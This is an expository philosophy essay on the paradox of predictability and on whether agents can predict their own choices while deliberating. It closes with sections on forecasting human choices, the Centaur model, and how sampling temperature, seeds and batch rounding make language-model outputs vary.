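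The test does not work for every voluntary act. If Ruth hates getting wet so much that she would take the umbrella whether or not she believed a forecast that she will take it, then she has as much reason to believe that forecast as the predicted date of an eclipse, even though she still chooses to take the umbrella.

Even where belief would make a difference, MacKay's argument does not show that the future is open. "It is raining and Ruth does not believe it" may be true, and everyone except Ruth can correctly believe it. If she came to believe that it was raining, the statement would become false, but that would not make the weather undetermined. The scientist's note can likewise be true even if Ruth's believing it would make it false. Whether anyone would show her the note was also determined, like everything else. MacKay's argument shows at most that she may be unable to use the note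 instead of making up her own mind.

### An avoider who works out the forecast

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that an agent can defeat a forecast without being shown it. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), call the two people in his argument the predictor and the avoider. The avoider wants above all not to be predicted. She has the same data and laws as the predictor, so she repeats his calculation, learns what he has predicted, and does something else. Scriven took this to prove that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable, even if physics involves no chance and the predictor's knowledge has no gaps.

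The predictor can't succeed by working out his prediction and then reversing it, though this is many people's first response. Lewis and Richardson explain that the avoider repeats the whole calculation, including any reversals, and acts against the final prediction.

They found a different mistake in the argument. Scriven assumes that the predictor and the avoider both have enough time and computing power to finish. But each has to work out what the other will calculate, so the amount of work each needs to do depends on how much the other does.

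Suppose, for simplicity, that the predictor and the avoider each need at least twice as many steps as the other to finish. If the avoider can do 100 steps, the predictor needs at least 200, but against a predictor who does 200, she needs at least 400. They therefore can't both finish, however many steps each can do. If he can do 400 and she can do 100, he finishes his prediction and she has to choose before she finds out what it is, so she can't guarantee that she will defeat it.

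Lewis and Richardson call Scriven's assumption the Compatibility Premise, and they see no reason to accept it. Without it, a powerful enough predictor could still exist for any given avoider, and a powerful enough avoider for any given predictor. It does not follow that one avoider could defeat every predictor, just as no number is larger than all others even though every number has a larger one. If Scriven gave the avoider unlimited time, they answer, the predictor could have unlimited time too. Unless the premise is true, both would then calculate forever, which they do not think is possible even in principle.

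This is a good reply to Scriven, but it does not affect the device with two lights. Somebody enters the forecast into the device, so it needs no computing power, and the same simple circuit would defeat a forecaster of any strength. Its success therefore depends on getting the forecast in time, not on containing anything too complicated for the forecaster to understand.

### Predicting from inside and from outside

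In 2010 Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers revived the debate by distinguishing external from embedded predictors. An external predictor stands outside the universe and cannot affect it, while an embedded predictor is part of the universe and can interact with it. According to Takács, they thought the paradox required three conditions: the predictor is embedded, the system whose behavior it predicts learns of the prediction, and that system then does the opposite.

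We can state the difference with a few equations. A computer must print a forecast, P, at 11.59, and the device turns on a light, A, at noon. Let 0 stand for red and 1 for green. The laws and the earlier state of the world already fix both P and A, and the wiring ensures that

A = 1 − P

For the forecast to be correct, we also need

P = A

Together these imply that P = 1 − P, so P must be one half, which the computer is not allowed to print.

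An external predictor makes its own forecast, Q, and only needs Q to equal A. This is always possible because nothing in the world depends on Q. Suppose the computer prints 0 whenever it cannot find a consistent answer. The external predictor can work out that P will be 0 and A will be 1, and correctly forecast a green light.

The computer may be able to work this out too. Rummens (2022) notes in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that an embedded predictor can have the correct answer stored in memory and still be unable to reveal it without making it false. The difficulty disappears if the predictor can withhold the answer. In one of Takács's examples, someone predicts that Jacob will vote for the Democrats and mails him the prediction, but he reads it only after voting. Astronomers don't need to withhold their predictions about Jupiter, because their calculations have no noticeable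 effect on its orbit.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, uses a row of dominoes to make the failure seem less mysterious. The last domino will fall unless a heavy block props it up. The forecaster has to indicate his prediction by placing the block in one of two slots. In the slot that means "it will fall", the block props up the domino, and in the slot that means "it will stand", it doesn't. Without these labels, the task is to make the domino fall while it is propped up or stand while it is unsupported, which is unsurprisingly impossible.

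Syrakos also asks where the calculation would break down if a computer with a mechanical arm had to simulate the whole room, itself included, and place the block accordingly. The simulation runs until the moment when the arm will move. The next step depends on which slot the computer will choose, and that choice depends on a result the simulation has not yet reached. If the computer provisionally assumes that the domino will fall, the simulated arm props it up and the domino stays standing. If the computer starts again with that result as its assumption, the domino falls. The answers alternate for ever, although the laws of this small world have no exceptions.

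### Whether the answer lies in the nature of laws

Dorst thinks we should still look for a deeper explanation. Last week's state of the world is already settled, and the laws seem to be too, so it is odd that a forecaster could not have correct information about both merely because somebody will switch on a device tomorrow.

According to Dorst, the philosopher Jenann Ismael answered this in her 2016 book *How Physics Makes Us Free* by questioning what laws of nature are. Many people think they govern events, but on a rival view named after Hume, they only summarise everything that ever happens. Dorst compares such laws to a melody, which depends on all its notes and does not make the pianist play them. On this view, the laws also summarise the forecast and the device's response. If the forecaster correctly derives a false forecast from the true state of the world, the laws he used cannot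 have been the correct summary.

In 2019 Ismael preferred a different explanation, that an embedded forecaster can never have all the information he needs about the state of the world. In relativity, for example, influences that have not reached the forecaster at 11.59 may still reach the device by noon. Dorst objects that the forecaster could guess the missing information, and if he guessed right, the paradox would return. Dorst therefore defends Ismael's earlier solution, but he admits that it works only if facts about the future do not yet exist, a view hard to reconcile with relativity.

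The possibility of a correct guess is less puzzling than Dorst suggests. If the forecaster's guess about last week's state is complete and correct, it implies both what he will print and that the device will do the opposite. So it implies that he will fail to finish the calculation, make a mistake in it, or print something other than its result. If we assume that he will do none of these things, we have already ruled out his guessing correctly, and no later event has to cause his guess to be wrong. This is true whether laws govern events or summarise them, so the paradox gives us little reason to prefer either view.

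Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, distinguishes what she calls interference from ignorance and disturbance. If a wall blocks your view, you are ignorant of a fact that already exists. If you open a fridge to see whether its light is on, you disturb the light, but there was still a fact about it before you opened the door. In a case of interference, the fact is not fixed independently of what you say about it. Examples include forecasts that change how people vote and asking a computer whether the answer it is about to give is "no".

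Ismael thinks interference explains a real sense in which the future is open from our position as part of the world. She does not claim that the universe as a whole comes into being moment by moment, and determinism may still be true.

### Turing's halting problem

Victor Gijsbers traced the paradox to a theorem about computers. Some programs eventually stop, while others run for ever. The halting problem is to find a general method for telling which will happen. Turing proved that no program can do this for every program and input, and we can sketch the proof in three steps:

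1. Suppose a program H always gives the correct answer to whether a given program, with a given input, will stop.
2. Write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H's answer is yes, D runs for ever. If the answer is no, D stops.
3. Give D its own text. If H's answer is that D will stop, D runs for ever. If the answer is that D will run for ever, D stops.

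H is therefore wrong about D, so no program can do what we supposed H could do.

D resembles the device with two lights, but it contains a copy of H, so nobody has to show it a forecast. According to Takács, Gijsbers concludes that the paradox requires neither an embedded predictor nor a revealed prediction. If a being outside the universe used the same procedure as H to make its forecasts, it would be wrong about a copy of D inside the universe.

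Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but denies that it explains the paradox in general. Nothing is undecidable in the example with the two lights, since anyone can work out that the computer will print 0 and the green light will come on. He adds that an external predictor could switch procedures, and the system inside the universe could not detect the change and adjust to it.

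Syrakos also objects that Turing's theorem does not make it impossible to forecast which light will come on at noon. The halting problem concerns whether a program will *ever* do something, whereas this forecast concerns a fixed time. We can always find out what a program does in its first million steps by running it for a million steps.

Both objections seem correct. D is a better model of Scriven's avoider, who also defeats a forecast by repeating the forecaster's calculation. But if D must act after five minutes and its copy of H takes ten to run, D cannot use H's answer. When D has a deadline, its success therefore depends on how much time D and H each have, as Lewis and Richardson said of Scriven's characters.

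### Forecasts that stay true when published

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Amanda Askell (2019) applies the paradox to deliberation. She considers the claim that if agents are free to choose, their actions cannot always be predicted, even with full information about the agents and even if they do not choose at random. Her example is Bob, a rebel whose acts a machine predicts with 99 per cent accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions. When he does see them, he performs an act if the machine gives it a probability below 50 per cent and refrains otherwise.

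Askell identifies three assumptions that cannot all be true: that some process always predicts correctly, that some process always does the opposite of what it receives as a prediction, and that someone can connect the two. We reject the first in the halting problem, while people usually reject the second in stories about time travellers who try to kill their own grandfathers. Askell thinks Bob's case is more like the halting problem, because it is hard to see what would stop him from defying the prediction. But she suggests that the resulting limit on prediction may not matter much, since it arises where a prediction affects what it predicts.

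Some predictions can have this effect and still be correct. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed how a pollster could publish an accurate election forecast even though voters react to it. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to help the underdog, so each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 costs her half a point. If the pollster publishes 60, she gets 55, and he is wrong. If F is the published figure, her actual share is

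60 − 0.5 × (F − 50)

This equals F when F is about 56.7. If he publishes that figure, she loses about 3.3 points and ends up with 56.7 per cent. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

Simon's argument does not depend on these particular numbers. If the forecast is 0, the actual share must be at least 0, and if the forecast is 100, the share can be at most 100. Provided that the share changes without any jumps as the forecast rises, the two must be equal somewhere in between. (Votes come in whole numbers, so in a real election they might only be very nearly equal.)

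The same argument works for some contrary agents. Suppose that whenever Karl hears a probability p that he will take his umbrella, he spins a wheel that makes him take it with probability 1 − p. Announcing 0.8 would be wrong, because he would then take it with probability 0.2, but announcing 0.5 would be correct. No announced probability would be correct for Bob, because his behaviour jumps at the point where the announced and actual probabilities would otherwise have been equal.

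| Announced probability of the act | Karl's resulting probability | Bob's resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A yes-or-no forecast amounts to a probability of 1 or 0, and both are wrong for Karl as well as for Bob. The equation P = 1 − P has the solution one half, but the computer had no way to express it. A forecast of 0.5 does not tell anyone what Karl will do this morning, but it is correct in the sense that if he hears it on 1,000 mornings, he will probably take the umbrella on about 500 of them.

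A published forecast can be more informative about a crowd, even if nobody in it leaves anything to chance. For example, 100 rebels might hear a forecast of what percentage of them will vote. The first votes only if the forecast is below 1 per cent, the second only if it is below 2 per cent, and so on up to the hundredth. If the forecast is 50 per cent, the last 50 vote and the first 50 stay at home, so the forecast is correct. Each rebel follows a strict rule and switches abruptly from voting to not voting, as Bob would, but their thresholds differ, so the total changes gradually as the forecast rises. In this case, the forecaster can even say which 50 will vote.

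### What the paradox implies about freedom

Takács gives the paradox more importance than most of the others do. She defines scientific determinism as a thesis that includes complete predictability, argues that the paradox refutes it, and concludes that this removes the greatest obstacle to free will. The paradox does refute the claim that an embedded predictor could correctly announce every event in advance. But it doesn't address the usual worry about determinism, because the past and the laws could allow only one act even if nobody could announce it beforehand.

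Other philosophers think the paradox reveals a kind of freedom compatible with determinism. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, a chapter of her book, Ismael (2016) suggests that we are free in a "concrete, practical sense" because we can act contrary to whatever anyone tells us we will do. The device with two lights also has this ability, but few people would call it free.

Unlike the device, Ruth can ignore a friend's remark that she will take her umbrella, but defy the same prediction from a salesman when she realises he is using it to manipulate her. Rummens and Cuypers called this take-it-or-leave-it control, and Rummens now prefers "counterpredictive control". The ability is valuable because Ruth responds to reasons. Her beliefs and desires might completely determine which predictions she defies, so compatibilists can welcome this ability, but it does not give libertarians the open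 choice they want.

Syrakos would like libertarian free will to exist and once hoped that the following argument might help to establish it. A computer predicts from the state of every atom in his body that he will go to the fridge, and tells him so, but he stays at his desk. He concludes that this would not prove he has free will, because the computer affects him by telling him its prediction, and a lifeless device could make the prediction false in the same way.

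So if Ruth defeats every forecast that Karl shows her, he learns that she is contrary, not that her choices involve chance or a special power of the will. He could learn more by sealing his forecasts in envelopes and opening them after she has acted. If they were often wrong, he would still have to find out whether anything had been undetermined or he did not know her well enough.

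## Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

Karl can seal a forecast in an envelope so that it has no effect on what Ruth does, but Ruth cannot hide her own forecast from herself. If she tries to predict whether she will take the umbrella while she is still deciding, she is predicting a choice that she is in the middle of making. Some philosophers think it is irrational for her even to try.

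An option-credence is an agent's credence, while deliberating, that it will take a given option. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that rational agents have no option-credences. Isaac Levi defended the same view with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On their view, Ruth may be certain that she will either take the umbrella or leave it, but she should not give taking it a credence of 0.7 or any other number. This restriction applies only to the choice she is making now. Levi allows her a credence about what she will do next week, and Karl may have one about what she will do this morning.

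### Bets on one's own acts

Philosophers often measure credences with bets. If Ruth's credence in rain is 0.3, she should pay up to 3 for a bet that pays 10 if it rains, and up to 30 for one that pays 100. Whatever the prize, she accepts the bet when the price divided by the prize is below 0.3 and refuses when it is above.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's argument that this method fails when the bet is on what she is about to do. Suppose she can do A, worth 10 to her, or B, worth 12. Without a bet, she does B. Someone then offers her one of the following bets, each paying out if she does A.

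| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Net gain | Worth of A with the bet | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 13 | Takes the bet and does A |
| 10 | 13 | 0.77 | 3 | 13 | Takes the bet and does A |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 11 | Refuses the bet and does B |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | Takes the bet and does A |

The bets that cost 1 and pay 4, or cost 10 and pay 13, offer very different odds, but she would take either because both raise the value of A to 13. The two bets at a ratio of 0.5 offer the same odds, yet she refuses one and takes the other. So there is no ratio at which she switches from accepting to refusing. Her willingness to bet depends on the net gain, which shows how large a reward would make A better than B, not how likely she thought she was to do A.

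Levi reached the same conclusion by letting the agent choose an act and a bet together. Suppose a bet on B pays 5. If Ruth takes it and does B, she gets 12 plus 5 minus the price, so she loses nothing even at a price of 5. The price divided by the prize is then 1, and if that ratio is her credence, she is certain that she will do B. But Levi thinks nobody can deliberate about an option she is certain she won't take. A would no longer be an option for Ruth, and the rules of rational choice would have nothing left to rule out. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi adds that an agent could have option-credences without contradiction, but they would be useless to her in deciding.

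### Betting is not deciding

Rabinowicz objects that betting on A is not the same as deciding to do it. Suppose Ruth takes a bet on A but might still end up doing B. With the bet that costs 1, she would then have 11, and with the bet that costs 10, only 2. Refusing both and doing B would give her 12. If q is the chance that she does A once she has bet on it, her expected results are

Bet costing 1: 13q + 11(1 − q), which is above 12 if q is above 0.5

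Bet costing 10: 13q + 2(1 − q), which is above 12 if q is above about 0.91

So the two bets are equally attractive only if she is sure she will do A after betting on it. Spohn's argument therefore seems to require her to be certain what she will choose, although its conclusion is that she should have no credence about this.

Levi replied that Ruth chooses the bet and the act as a package, and that a package is an option for her only if she can be sure of carrying it out. This protects his argument, but the bet then no longer measures anything by itself. Rabinowicz accepts that an agent has no stable betting price for her present options, because the offer of a bet changes how likely she is to take them. He concludes that credences are not always betting prices.

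*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016) also rejects the betting argument. Hájek is very confident, for example, that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably lie awake until five in the morning. Offering the bet would destroy the confidence it was supposed to measure, but he had that confidence beforehand.

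Rabinowicz describes a way of betting that might avoid this interference. Ruth agrees to a price for a bet on A without any idea whether she will have to buy or sell it, so agreeing gives her no motive to do A or to avoid it. Suppose the prize is 10 and her credence in A is 0.4. At a price of 3 she would expect to lose if she had to sell, and at 5 she would expect to lose if she had to buy. If she guards against the worse case, she will agree only to a price of 4, which reveals her credence. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely have so little idea which side they will have to take. Still, the example makes it hard to argue that option-credences could have no connection with betting.

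### What option-credences might be for

Spohn also had a simpler argument: Ruth picks the act she likes best, however probable it is, so her credence in the act plays no part in her choice. Rabinowicz answers that a useless belief need not disappear. If Ruth had good evidence yesterday that she would take the umbrella, starting to deliberate does not undermine that evidence. He also thinks option-credences can save time, since she need not think hard about an unattractive option that she is very unlikely to choose.

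Hájek finds several uses for them in theories of choice. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory evaluates an act by the probabilities of its outcomes given the act, and the usual definition of such a probability is

P(outcome, given the act) = P(outcome and act) ÷ P(act)

The agent then needs a credence in the act itself. But this is probably the weakest of Hájek's examples. Ruth can think she has a 0.3 chance of getting wet if she leaves the umbrella, even if she has no view about how likely she is to leave it. Ramsey thought so, and Hájek himself would prefer to treat conditional probabilities as basic.

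Game theorists use option-credences in other ways. In a correlated equilibrium, players act on signals, as drivers do at traffic lights, and the standard account assumes that every player knows how likely each player, including herself, is to take each action. Trembling-hand equilibrium allows for a tiny chance that any player will act by mistake, and each player takes her own possible mistakes into account.

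Brian Skyrms made the most ambitious use of option-credences in 1990, when he described deliberation as a process of revising them. The agent starts with a credence in each option, calculates the options' expected utilities, becomes more confident that she will take the better ones, and repeats the calculation. Frank Arntzenius later proposed that she has finished deliberating when her credences stop changing, even if none of them is close to 1.

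Their approach suits cases where an agent's inclination is evidence about her situation. In a well-known story, Death has an appointment with a man tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo, and has chosen the city by predicting where the man will go. Suppose the prediction is perfectly reliable and the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo is 0.7. He should then have the same credence that Death will be there. Since Death's plans are already fixed, Damascus looks safer, and he starts to lean that way. But as he becomes more confident that he will choose Damascus, Aleppo begins to look safer. His credences settle only at 0.5 for each city. This process would be difficult to describe without option-credences.

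Hájek also thinks that giving up option-credences would have implausible consequences. Suppose that at noon your credence that you will order red wine tonight is 0.5. If deliberating agents have no option-credences, you lose that credence when you open the menu at seven and start deliberating, though you have learned nothing that bears on it. It also seems obvious that you are more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol, even while you are choosing.

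The gaps would spread to other beliefs. If you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq, you couldn't have a credence that she will worry, because you could then work out your credence that you will go to Iraq.

### Answering "will I?" by settling "shall I?"

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that credences often lapse for a while. Miss Marple is 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. She finds new evidence at lunch and spends the afternoon thinking it over. At three o'clock it would be misleading to say that her credence is still 75 per cent, but she does not yet have a new one. If deliberating is also a way of updating one's beliefs, a similar gap while an agent deliberates should not surprise us.

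The comparison makes the gaps less alarming, but it does not show that a deliberator must have them. Marple might keep her probability of 75 per cent until she has finished thinking, and if she could think instantly she would have no gap. Hájek can also ask why Ruth should have less of an opinion than Karl about what she will choose. She knows everything he knows about her habits, and she can also feel which way she is leaning.

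To answer this, Liu and Price use an idea called transparency, which they take mainly from Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your mind. You answer the question about your belief by answering a question about the weather. But if someone asks what you believed yesterday, or what Karl believes, you have to look for evidence about a person's state of mind.

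Moran thinks the same is true of action. When Ruth asks herself "Will I take the umbrella?", she ordinarily answers by deciding whether to take it, and she looks at the sky and the forecast rather than her past behavior. She then knows what she will do because she has made up her mind, not because she has studied herself. According to Liu and Price, this way of finding out displaces the way an observer would use. Ruth's extra knowledge of herself comes from deciding, so she does not have it as evidence while she is still undecided.

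They illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question by making a decision and the second by making a prediction, which keeps turning out wrong. Finally she asks, sarcastically, whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today. He can't consider the second question separately, because he answers both by deciding whether to have toast.

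A phone in the guest's pocket could still calculate a 70 per cent chance that he will order toast. Liu and Price reply that the phone isn't part of the agent, because it isn't responsible for what he decides. They concede that anyone who counts the guest and his phone as one agent, or calls a stored forecast a credence, can truthfully say that deliberating agents have option-credences.

Some of the dispute seems to be about words. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price discuss the decision theorist James Joyce, who rejects Levi's thesis. Joyce thinks that forming an intention involves coming to believe that one will act, so Ruth's growing inclination to take the umbrella is a rising credence. But he agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and that a free agent may set aside the evidence about what she is likely to do.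 Ramsey would have called the same inclination an intention and not a belief, because he thought that deciding whether to act was a matter of making something true rather than discovering whether it was.

Disagreement remains about longer deliberations. Suppose Anna is still weighing job offers in two cities and has to sign a lease today. She might pay extra for a lease she can cancel, and how much extra she should pay depends on how likely she thinks she is to leave. Levi could say that while she considers the lease, she is free to predict which job she will choose later. But then she can alternate between choosing and predicting all week, and deliberation rules out prediction only while she is actually trying to settle which job to take. Transparency makes that narrower claim plausible, but it gives much less support to the idea that a person has no credence about her choice from the day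 she starts thinking about it until the day she decides.

### The marathon and the lottery

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks that Hájek defeats most of the arguments for the thesis but misses the problem that makes it attractive. She finds his examples, such as ordering wine, too easy. Her main example, taken from Berislav Marušić, is a woman considering running a marathon. Running it would take months of training, and she has kept only about 30 per cent of her past resolutions to exercise. If she believes that she will stick to her training, she goes against her evidence, but if she believes that she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. People face the same difficulty when they marry or give up smoking.

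Vavova compares her with a runner who never abandons her training but has a 30 per cent chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker who cared only about prediction would offer the same odds on both women. But the woman who struggles to train can decide to keep going, while the other runner can't decide to win the lottery. Vavova thinks the struggling woman would be mistaken to treat giving up as something that might just happen to her, and that this mistake could make her more likely to give up.

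Ignoring how often people fail would also be a mistake, because a smoker who does so may try to quit during a stressful month with nobody to help. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. On her view, a deliberator may have credences about which option she will choose, but they should not affect her thinking in the way they affect a bookmaker's. Vavova tentatively suggests two explanations for this difference: the runner might be more confident of success than the statistics alone would justify, because success is up to her, or she might treat the statistics as weaker evidence than the odds in a lottery.

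One problem with suggesting that she should be more confident is that her record already reflects her freedom to persevere. Keeping her earlier resolutions was also up to her, and she kept only 30 per cent of them. She has better grounds for confidence if she changes something. Suppose people like her finish their training 30 per cent of the time when they train alone and 60 per cent of the time when they train with a partner. She can use these figures to decide how to train, and even Spohn and Levi would allow this, because each figure is conditional on a choice she has yet to make. Someone who finds a partner can then resolve to finish, meaning that she will do her best while admitting that she may fail. It is less clear whether this is enough for a sincere resolution, particularly a wedding vow.

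### Why the future may seem open

If Spohn and Levi are right, Ruth has no credence at 8.14 that she will take the umbrella. Karl, watching from across the street, has a credence of 0.95 that she will. Only Ruth's point of view lacks a credence, so Karl can still forecast her choice correctly. Rabinowicz quotes Immanuel Kant, who went further and wrote that even if we could predict a man's conduct as certainly as an eclipse, we could still say that he was free.

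The gap may help explain why the future seems open to people who are choosing. While Ruth deliberates, she has to treat both taking the umbrella and leaving it as real possibilities, since otherwise she would have nothing to decide. She also has what Velleman calls epistemic freedom. Whether she concludes that she will take the umbrella or leave it, her conclusion will normally make itself true.

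All of this would be the same if the state of the world a century ago had already fixed what Ruth would do. She would still have to compare her options before she knew which she preferred, and her conclusion would still make itself true. We should expect a choice to feel open to the person making it whether or not determinism is true, so that feeling is not evidence against determinism. It is not evidence against determination by reasons either, because Ruth's beliefs about the rain and her dislike of getting wet could completely settle her choice even if she had no belief yet about what she would choose.

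If Hájek is right, people can feel that their options are open even when they have a credence for each one. He points out that someone who is certain she will order the red wine is still able to order the white. Ruth could give herself a 95 per cent chance of taking the umbrella, agree with Karl's forecast, and still have to decide whether to pick it up.

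## How far beliefs and values predict what people and language models do

Karl gives Ruth a 95 per cent chance of taking her umbrella because he knows what she thinks about the rain and how much she dislikes getting wet. If beliefs and desires determine every choice, his forecasts should improve as he learns more about both. Researchers have tested such forecasts, first on people and more recently on language models. People are hard to predict partly because they often answer the same question differently when asked again.

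### The same question three times in a row

In most experiments on repeated choices, other questions come between the repetitions, and nobody tells the participants that a question will return. If someone chooses one gamble at first and a different one when the same question returns twenty minutes later, economists have three main explanations. Her tastes may have shifted slightly, she may have made a mistake, or she may have wanted to vary her answers.

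To distinguish these explanations, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, also asked questions three times in a row and told participants about the repetition. In a later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, they report that 71 per cent still gave different answers. People who switched when the repetitions came in a row also tended to switch when the repetitions were far apart.

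*Deliberately Stochastic* (2018), a theoretical paper that Ortoleva co-wrote, concludes that people seem to vary their answers on purpose when asked the same question repeatedly. Tastes are unlikely to change within seconds, and a person who knows that the question is the same can easily repeat her answer. The paper also cites an experiment in which many people chose to let a lottery decide between the options. Applicants to German universities, who had to submit several rankings, showed a similar pattern in data the paper cites.

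Expected utility theory has trouble explaining why people deliberately mix their choices between two gambles. If one gamble has an expected utility of 5 and the other 4, choosing each half the time averages 4.5, less than always choosing the first. A person who follows the theory would therefore mix them only if she valued them equally. People who mix on purpose may want something the theory leaves out, such as protection against regret.

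In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) found the same inconsistency and reported that neither task difficulty nor mental load explains it. People in their experiment varied their answers more when the gambles' most noticeable features conflicted, for example when the gambles differed in their chances of an extreme outcome. Other economists still attribute much of the inconsistency to noise in how the brain weighs evidence.

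If people vary their answers on purpose, their desires explain why they switch. But a wish to try both gambles does not explain why someone takes the first gamble before the second. She may choose the order arbitrarily, as people do when they take one sweet from a bowl of identical ones. She also remembers her earlier answer when the question is repeated, and may want the second gamble precisely because she has already taken the first. The experiment therefore shows that someone who knows the question and a person's general tastes will often forecast her answer wrongly, but it does not show that identical beliefs and desires can lead to different choices.

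### How high a forecast can score

Suppose that Ruth faces the same two gambles many times and picks A on 80 per cent of occasions, and that Karl can see nothing that distinguishes one occasion from another. The best he can do is forecast A every time, and he will be right 80 per cent of the time. If he tries to imitate her by forecasting B on one occasion in five, chosen at random, he does worse:

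0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between two options, picking her favourite with probability p each time, independently of her other choices. The best forecast of each choice is right with probability p, but any two of her choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 80 per cent, they agree 68 per cent of the time. A researcher who finds that people repeat their choices 68 per cent of the time should therefore not conclude that no forecast could beat 68 per cent.

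The ceiling applies only to forecasters with the same information as Karl. If Ruth picks B exactly when she has slept badly, which happens one night in five, then someone who knows how she slept can predict her choice every time. Karl's errors show that he is missing something, but not that her choice involved irreducible chance. He could be missing one of her beliefs or desires, so his errors don't rule out that her reasons determine her choice. If he is missing only how she slept, her reasons do not determine her choice, even though the choice is perfectly predictable.

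### A model trained on ten million choices

Most theories of choice cover only a narrow range of tasks. Prospect theory, perhaps the best-known account of how people choose between gambles, does not explain how they learn, plan or explore. Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to predict behaviour in all these areas with a single model, described in the preprint *Centaur* (2024) and in *Nature* (2025).

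*Centaur* presents Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments transcribed into ordinary language, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The researchers took an existing language model, which *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) identifies as Llama 3.1 70B, and trained a small set of added parameters to predict what each participant did next. *Centaur* reports accurate predictions even for experiments that were not in the training data. Some of these had a new cover story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships, while others had a different structure or came from an entirely new area.

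A model of this kind gives a probability for each possible response, so researchers usually score it by the probability it gave to what the person actually did. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. In Ruth's case, a forecaster who always gives A a probability of 0.8 has an average penalty of 0.50. One who always says 0.5 averages 0.69, and one who always says 0.99 averages 0.93, because each of the rare misses adds a large penalty. No forecaster with Karl's information can average below 0.50, so a penalty well above zero may reflect people's inconsistency rather than a bad model.

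Centaur's success is good evidence that people behave in regular ways in psychological experiments, but weaker evidence that their beliefs and values produce the regularity. Centaur uses the text of an experiment, including a person's earlier responses, to assign a probability to her next response, without first estimating her credences and utilities and calculating what they favour. It could predict responses just as well if people acted largely from habit.

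According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Centaur's developers see it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition because they take reproducing behaviour to indicate some alignment with the mechanisms of the human mind. But very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, a machine that uses radium and one that uses the digits of π may behave the same way. To test whether beliefs and values predict choices, researchers need to estimate them separately and then see whether the choices follow. This is easier with a language model because researchers can inspect its internal state and rerun it from the same starting point.

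### How chance enters a language model's choice

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(option) = e^(score of the option ÷ T) ÷ Σ e^(score of each option ÷ T)

T is the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose there are only two options, with scores of 2 and 1.

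| Temperature | Probability of the first option | Probability of the second option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 (always take the highest score) | 1 | 0 |

The computer then draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first option covers the numbers up to 0.73, so a draw of 0.80 selects the second. At a temperature of 0.5, the same draw selects the first option, which now covers the numbers up to 0.88.

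The draw usually comes from a deterministic calculation on a number called a seed, so anyone who records the seed can repeat the draw. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that accepts a seed with each request and can reproduce the output even at temperatures above zero.

The choice here is clearly determined, but not by reasons alone. Whatever the model has computed in favour of each option can affect the choice only through the scores, and the scores fix only probabilities. The seed, which is not a reason for choosing any option, settles which one the computer selects. It has the same role as Ruth's bad night, except that an engineer can record and reuse it.

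Small differences can also grow over a long answer. If two runs have a 1 in 1,000 chance of diverging at each token, they have a 37 per cent chance of still being the same after 1,000 tokens. Once they diverge, the model is continuing a different text in each run, and may end with a different action.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Language models often give different answers to the same question even at a temperature of zero, where they don't choose words at random. The company Thinking Machines Lab investigated why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

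When a computer rounds numbers, the order in which it adds them can change the total. Suppose it keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. A language model's scores come from enormous numbers of such sums, so the order of addition can affect their last digits.

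Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of the additions varied mainly because of how busy the server was. A server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the sums. The resulting differences in rounding rarely matter, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one scores higher. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a graphics chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable sequence. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the lab says that a typical run usually contains no additions of the kind this would affect.

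Engineers can prevent this by using calculations that give the same result for every batch size. LMSYS reports that this change slowed its software by about 34 per cent on average, compared with a slowdown of 61.5 per cent in the original post by Thinking Machines Lab.

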